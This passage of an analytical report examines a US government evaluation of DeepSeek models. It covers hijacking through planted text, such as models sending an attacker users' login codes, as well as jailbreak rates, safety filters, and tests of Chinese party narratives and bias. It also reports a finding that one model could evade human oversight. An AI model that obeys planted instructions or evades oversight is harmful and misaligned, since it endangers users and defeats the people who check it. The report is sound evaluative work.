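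Evidence from later models is mixed. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint UK-US study, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Three months later, the private testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek second overall on its cybersecurity test, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. Both results can be right, since the models and tests differ. But DeepSeek's worst scores in 2025 were in hacking, and that gap may no longer exist.

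### Hijacking: 12 times what?

The rates behind the 12-times figure show that hijacking was common. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models. In another set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, according to Daily Security Review. The tests were simulated, but an office that gave an agent access to real email would have good reason to worry about these rates.

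The "US frontier models" in the 12-times figure are only GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI did test gpt-oss, an American open model, and wrote in its full report that it "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models. So Hartford was wrong to suggest that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, though right that Llama and the French company Mistral's models were missing. The gpt-oss result is also much weaker than the headline, because "matched" could mean that gpt-oss was about as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's best model. Some of the 12-times gap may therefore be a gap between expensive closed models and open ones, and CAISI would have needed to test several more open models to find out how much.

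GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since done far better. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models, though not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI used a private test for this, so the objection about reproducibility applies here too, although these results favored a Chinese model.

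### Jailbreaking and the missing filter

Ticong reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to 95–100% of harmful requests and the American models to 5–12%, compared with NIST's 94% and 8%. The exact rate depends on the requests and the technique, but DeepSeek's models hardly resisted in both sets of results.

Others had found the same weakness in R1 months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26%. Cisco is an American company, so a strongly sceptical reader could discount this result too.

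It is harder to discount DeepSeek. For the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company combined 2,232 jailbreaking templates with its own set of harmful questions and used a version of GPT-4o to judge the answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers under jailbreaking |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, without filter | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, without filter | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 30.4% |
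| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% |
| o1 | 12.1% |

The first number is close to CAISI's 94%, although DeepSeek tested the original R1 and CAISI tested the revised version. The table is also relevant to Hartford's complaint that CAISI left out older American models, because GPT-4o was eight months older than R1 and resisted jailbreaking far better.

The second number is the best argument on DeepSeek's side. The filter belongs to DeepSeek's own online service. It checks each request against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than any of the American models, but 87.3% of the requests were rejected. CAISI tested the weights without the filter. The closed American models are available only through their developers' services, and CAISI says in its GLM-5.2 assessment that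 it tested such models with their usual filters on. If it did the same in 2025, it compared a model without its filter to models with theirs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an academic study that also found R1 less safe than a closed OpenAI model, lists this kind of comparison as a limitation, because outsiders can't see what protects the closed model.

The comparison is a fair test of what someone gets by downloading DeepSeek, but a poor test of which company is better at training models to refuse. Still, two results suggest that filters don't explain all of the difference in safety. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, while the American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, did not. And DeepSeek's own V3, with no filter, gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1. Evidently, a developer can release open weights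 that resist common jailbreaks better than R1 did.

CAISI notes that people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusal behavior entirely. A low jailbreaking rate for gpt-oss or GLM-5.2 therefore means that casual misuse is harder, but it is little assurance against a skilled attacker. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when jailbroken, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

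### Tests by Chinese groups

Two Chinese evaluations from late 2026 give some idea of what testers outside the US government find. DeepSeek commissioned the first, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia states that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed the fee in advance. A customer can still influence an assessment by choosing whom to hire, but the findings are not especially favorable. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. Concordia also found the model substantially safer than the April version.

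The second came from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 tests on the smaller V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier V4 models but still able to evade human oversight in some situations.

Neither group tested the 2025 models or repeated CAISI's attacks, so their results can't confirm the 94% or the 12-times figure. Fangcun's results have little bearing on hijacking by planted text. Concordia's are more relevant to the dispute because they fit CAISI's general finding that determined users can get around the safety training of DeepSeek's models. They also support the advice in DeepSeek's own paper that anyone who builds a service on such a model should add a filter.

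## Was the test of Communist Party narratives political, and was the presentation?

A political order could have shaped the test of Communist Party narratives more easily than any other part of the evaluation. Unlike a maths problem, which has the same right answer whoever sets it, this test required someone to decide which claims were misleading, and an arm of the US government made that decision.

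### How the test worked

CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. Its dataset paired the questions with "narrative flags", the party talking points to look for in the answers. CAISI later gave the name "CCP alignment score" to the average percentage of those talking points that a model goes along with.

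If a question about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square has four talking points attached, an answer that repeats one of them scores 25%. An answer that repeats none scores zero, and a refusal to answer presumably does too. CAISI describes high-scoring models as "censored", but the score seems to measure repetition of propaganda better than refusal to answer.

CAISI built the test itself, and NIST doesn't say which of its outside partners, if any, worked on it. The State Department is an obvious candidate. In July 2025, about two weeks before the AI Action Plan came out, Reuters reported on a memo about a joint project of the State and Commerce Departments, in a story The Standard ran as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. Officials were asking models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, then scoring whether each model engaged and how closely its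 answers followed Beijing's line. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and its test looks much the same, but the story doesn't mention CAISI, so the connection is only a reasonable guess.

The memo gives two examples of what officials counted as following Beijing's line. One was boilerplate praise for "stability and social harmony" in answers about Tiananmen, which plainly evades the question. The other was support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. Governments disagree about those claims, so calling that support "inaccurate" is itself a political judgement. If CAISI's list included both kinds of answer, its score partly measures disagreement with American foreign policy.

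NIST's announcement also doesn't say whether people or another AI model graded the answers, or how CAISI checked the grading. Academic researchers usually explain both. For example, to grade political answers in two languages for *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two people per language label a sample of 500 and a third settle disagreements. They then tested six AI models as graders against those labels and used the one that agreed best.

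### Small rates behind "four times"

Ticong reported the rates that NIST's announcement left out. V3.1 matched misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the US reference models. That is about double the American rate in English and four to six times the rate in Chinese. NIST's "four times" figure is for DeepSeek's models as a group, which includes R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the end of 2025.

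A ratio doesn't show how large the rates are, since 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% are both "four times". Out of a hundred listed talking points, V3.1 would repeat about five in English and an American model two or three, a difference that a company building an English-language coding tool could reasonably ignore. In Chinese, the difference is nine or ten talking points in a hundred, which ought to worry anyone building a news or teaching product for Chinese speakers.

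The averages may also hide how a model behaves on particular subjects. A score of 12% could come from a model that repeats about one talking point in eight on every subject, or from one that is reliable on most subjects and recites the whole party line on a few. Those few might well be the subjects that matter most to a user in Taiwan or a Uyghur abroad.

CAISI may have understated the problem by asking only about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports an experiment with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Moonshot's Kimi switched to party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers ignored the country in the question and recited China's official positions instead. These figures count whole answers, while CAISI's score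 counts talking points, so they don't contradict the 5% and 12%. But they suggest that a low score on questions about China is weak evidence that a model will avoid party messaging on questions about other countries.

### The Kimi K2 scores

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

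CAISI had expanded both the questions and the list of talking points it flags since September, and it warned that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Kimi scoring twice as high as V3.1 in Chinese therefore does not show that it is twice as bad. The score is a percentage of the list, so if CAISI added talking points that Chinese models repeat readily, the same model would score higher without having changed.

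Comparisons within the new test are sound because CAISI gave every model the same list. It also tested GPT-5, an Alibaba model and two versions of DeepSeek's R1, and Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528. The December results also complicate the claim, in the memo Reuters saw, that each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship. V3.1 came out after R1-0528, yet CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored.

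CAISI reported these results more carefully than NIST had reported DeepSeek's. The summary describes Kimi as "highly censored in Chinese" and "relatively uncensored" in the other three languages, which is useful to a buyer and fairly favorable to Moonshot. NIST's 2025 heading was "DeepSeek models advance Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives", and it didn't mention language. "Advance" also suggests a purpose, while the sentence under the heading says only that the models "echoed" the narratives.

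### Who has tested American models for American bias?

Hartford correctly complained that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". The American models answered the same questions as DeepSeek's, but a list of Chinese talking points can't be used to detect whether a model repeats misleading claims from Washington. That would require a second list, and the AI Action Plan called only for the Chinese one.

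Researchers outside the US government have also tested for bias in only one direction. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They wrote 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news, asked each in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and collected 7,200 answers. They measured Chinese propaganda and anti-US sentiment, so a model could have praised American policy in every answer without doing badly on either measure.

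Lim and Röttger looked for bias in both directions. They gathered 13,374 news articles, about half from Chinese outlets writing about the US and half from American outlets writing about China, and picked 60 political issues from them. They put each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, with three framings of the issue and in two languages, which made 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that were favourable to the issue, then the percentage that were critical. Most of the rest were neutral.

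| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2 / 33.4 | 31.3 / 17.9 | 22.1 / 10.5 | 27.1 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11.9 / 39.7 | 22.0 / 32.6 | 20.9 / 17.8 | 24.3 / 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1 / 34.1 | 38.0 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 19.2 | 16.6 / 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8 / 27.1 | 39.0 / 10.8 | 13.2 / 19.0 | 14.3 / 30.4 |

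In both languages, both American models were more often favourable than critical on US issues, while both Chinese models were more often critical. So the models from each country show a national slant, and CAISI's test could have detected only the Chinese one.

The language of the prompt mattered slightly more than the model's nationality. When prompted in English, DeepSeek-V3 was critical on China issues about as often as GPT-4o-mini. When prompted in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini was more often favourable than critical. But the American models were clearly more critical on Tibet, Chinese cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs.

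These numbers measure attitude, not accuracy. A critical answer about the treatment of Uyghurs may be correct, so the table doesn't show that American models mislead people as often as Chinese ones do. Some of the issues are also awkward to score. The US list includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the US, and an answer that approves of that isn't really pro-American. None of the four models was in CAISI's comparison.

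*Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed study, found only limited evidence that they do. GPT-4o-mini, Grok, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral rated six world leaders from 1 to 5 on several areas of policy. The American models rated President Trump unfavourably, and Mistral rated President Macron no higher than the others did. DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi Jinping, but it rated Xi significantly higher than the other three models did, especially in simplified Chinese.

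### Party narratives in American models

American models also repeat some of Beijing's claims, as their 2–3% in CAISI's test implies. A study in *Nature*, described in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), traces this partly to Chinese state media in the models' training text. The researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure only how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, so a slightly friendlier answer counts as much as outright propaganda.

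The same article reports tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The board asked ten models, most of them American, for political criticism of various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about countries with freer speech. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family as the Opus 4 in CAISI's comparison, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so a developer can evidently avoid such refusals.

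Hartford's explanation for the narratives finding was that a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese perspectives. The main experiment in the *Nature* paper supports this. The researchers took Llama 2, an American model whose training data included almost no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Without any instruction to favour the party, the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

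But data probably explains only part of DeepSeek's behavior. In the study of world leaders, the model's written reasoning about Xi routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and its answers then left those topics out. That looks more like a rule learned in training than a viewpoint absorbed from newspapers.

*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, paid for by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, distinguishes censorship, which withholds information, from "guidance", which selects what the user is told. After R1 came out, developers released versions that no longer refused questions about Tiananmen and assumed they had removed the party's influence, but tests showed that the guidance was still there. Colville and colleagues tried models from ten companies, including some that other developers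 had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it. Their study is qualitative, so it gives no rate to compare with CAISI's, and its sponsor is a government agency with its own interest in foreign propaganda. Still, the study came from outside the Trump administration, and it supports both CAISI's basic finding and its choice to count talking points instead of refusals.

The evaluation is therefore probably right that DeepSeek's models repeat party narratives more than American models do, at least in Chinese. The political choices were to test for only one country's narratives and to announce the result as a ratio.

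### The report's wording and Lutnick's

In its report, CAISI wrote that the spread of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick went much further in the NIST announcement. He called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI", declared that "American AI dominates", and said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

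That last claim goes well beyond the tests. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, but "foreign AI" also includes models it did not test, such as those from France's Mistral. The hijacking results are evidence of danger, but DeepSeek's lower capability scores, on which Lutnick based the claim of dominance, are not. In saying "dominates", Lutnick also ignored CAISI's own caveats and the near-parity that even the hawks at FDD saw in science and maths.

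Lutnick was more precise on X. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he also said that DeepSeek "lags far behind", but he singled out cyber tasks, where the gap was large.

A cabinet secretary promoting American products in a press release is ordinary politics, and readers can discount it. The rest of the announcement is a bigger problem because it looks like a neutral summary by a standards agency. CAISI titled its report *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, and NIST's headline added "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". Most people who heard about the evaluation will have seen NIST's version, without the caveats.

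CAISI's later publications are plainer, with titles such as *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The Kimi page has no quotation from Lutnick, and near the top CAISI describes the model as the most capable yet from a Chinese developer. CAISI opens the GLM-5.2 assessment by calling the model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". That assessment also has no test of party narratives, although the AI Action Plan had called for such tests of Chinese models. CAISI could therefore report on Chinese models without the slogans, though the change in tone can't show what anyone intended in September 2025.

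### Who controls what CAISI publishes

CAISI lacks the legal independence of a central bank or a court. It answers to the Commerce Department, whose secretary can be dismissed by the president at any time. In September 2025 the secretary had the most obvious power over the evaluation's release and was also quoted in it saying that American AI dominates.

In June 2026, the White House showed that it could also intervene. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on measuring advanced models' hacking abilities. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd, the order told the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of another security agency to set up a classified process for doing so. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, news broke that the White House was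 reining in CAISI.

Budd sent the letter on 26 June to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. He accepted a role for the NSA and asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that the leading American laboratories trust CAISI's staff. He also praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, so even CAISI's defender valued it partly as a way to advertise an American lead.

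CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 followed within weeks. The cover is dated 8 July, but the text includes a market value from 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it after the cover date. The assessment contains the kind of result that a strict ban would have stopped. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from known software flaws, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

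The unit, now called CAISSI, is still responsible for evaluating models, according to NIST. But it can publish only with the administration's consent, and some of the hacking tests may move into the classified process, where outsiders could no longer check them.

There appears to be no public evidence that officials altered the 2025 results. Hartford accuses the government of lying, but bases the accusation on motive, wording and missing comparisons, and doesn't identify a changed score or a suppressed test. CAISI also published several results that an official trying to embarrass DeepSeek would have wanted to remove, such as the near-ties in general knowledge and V3.1's wins over the American open-weight model. Tampering would be hardest to detect in the narratives test, because CAISI chose the questions and talking points itself and no outside group appears to have repeated the test.
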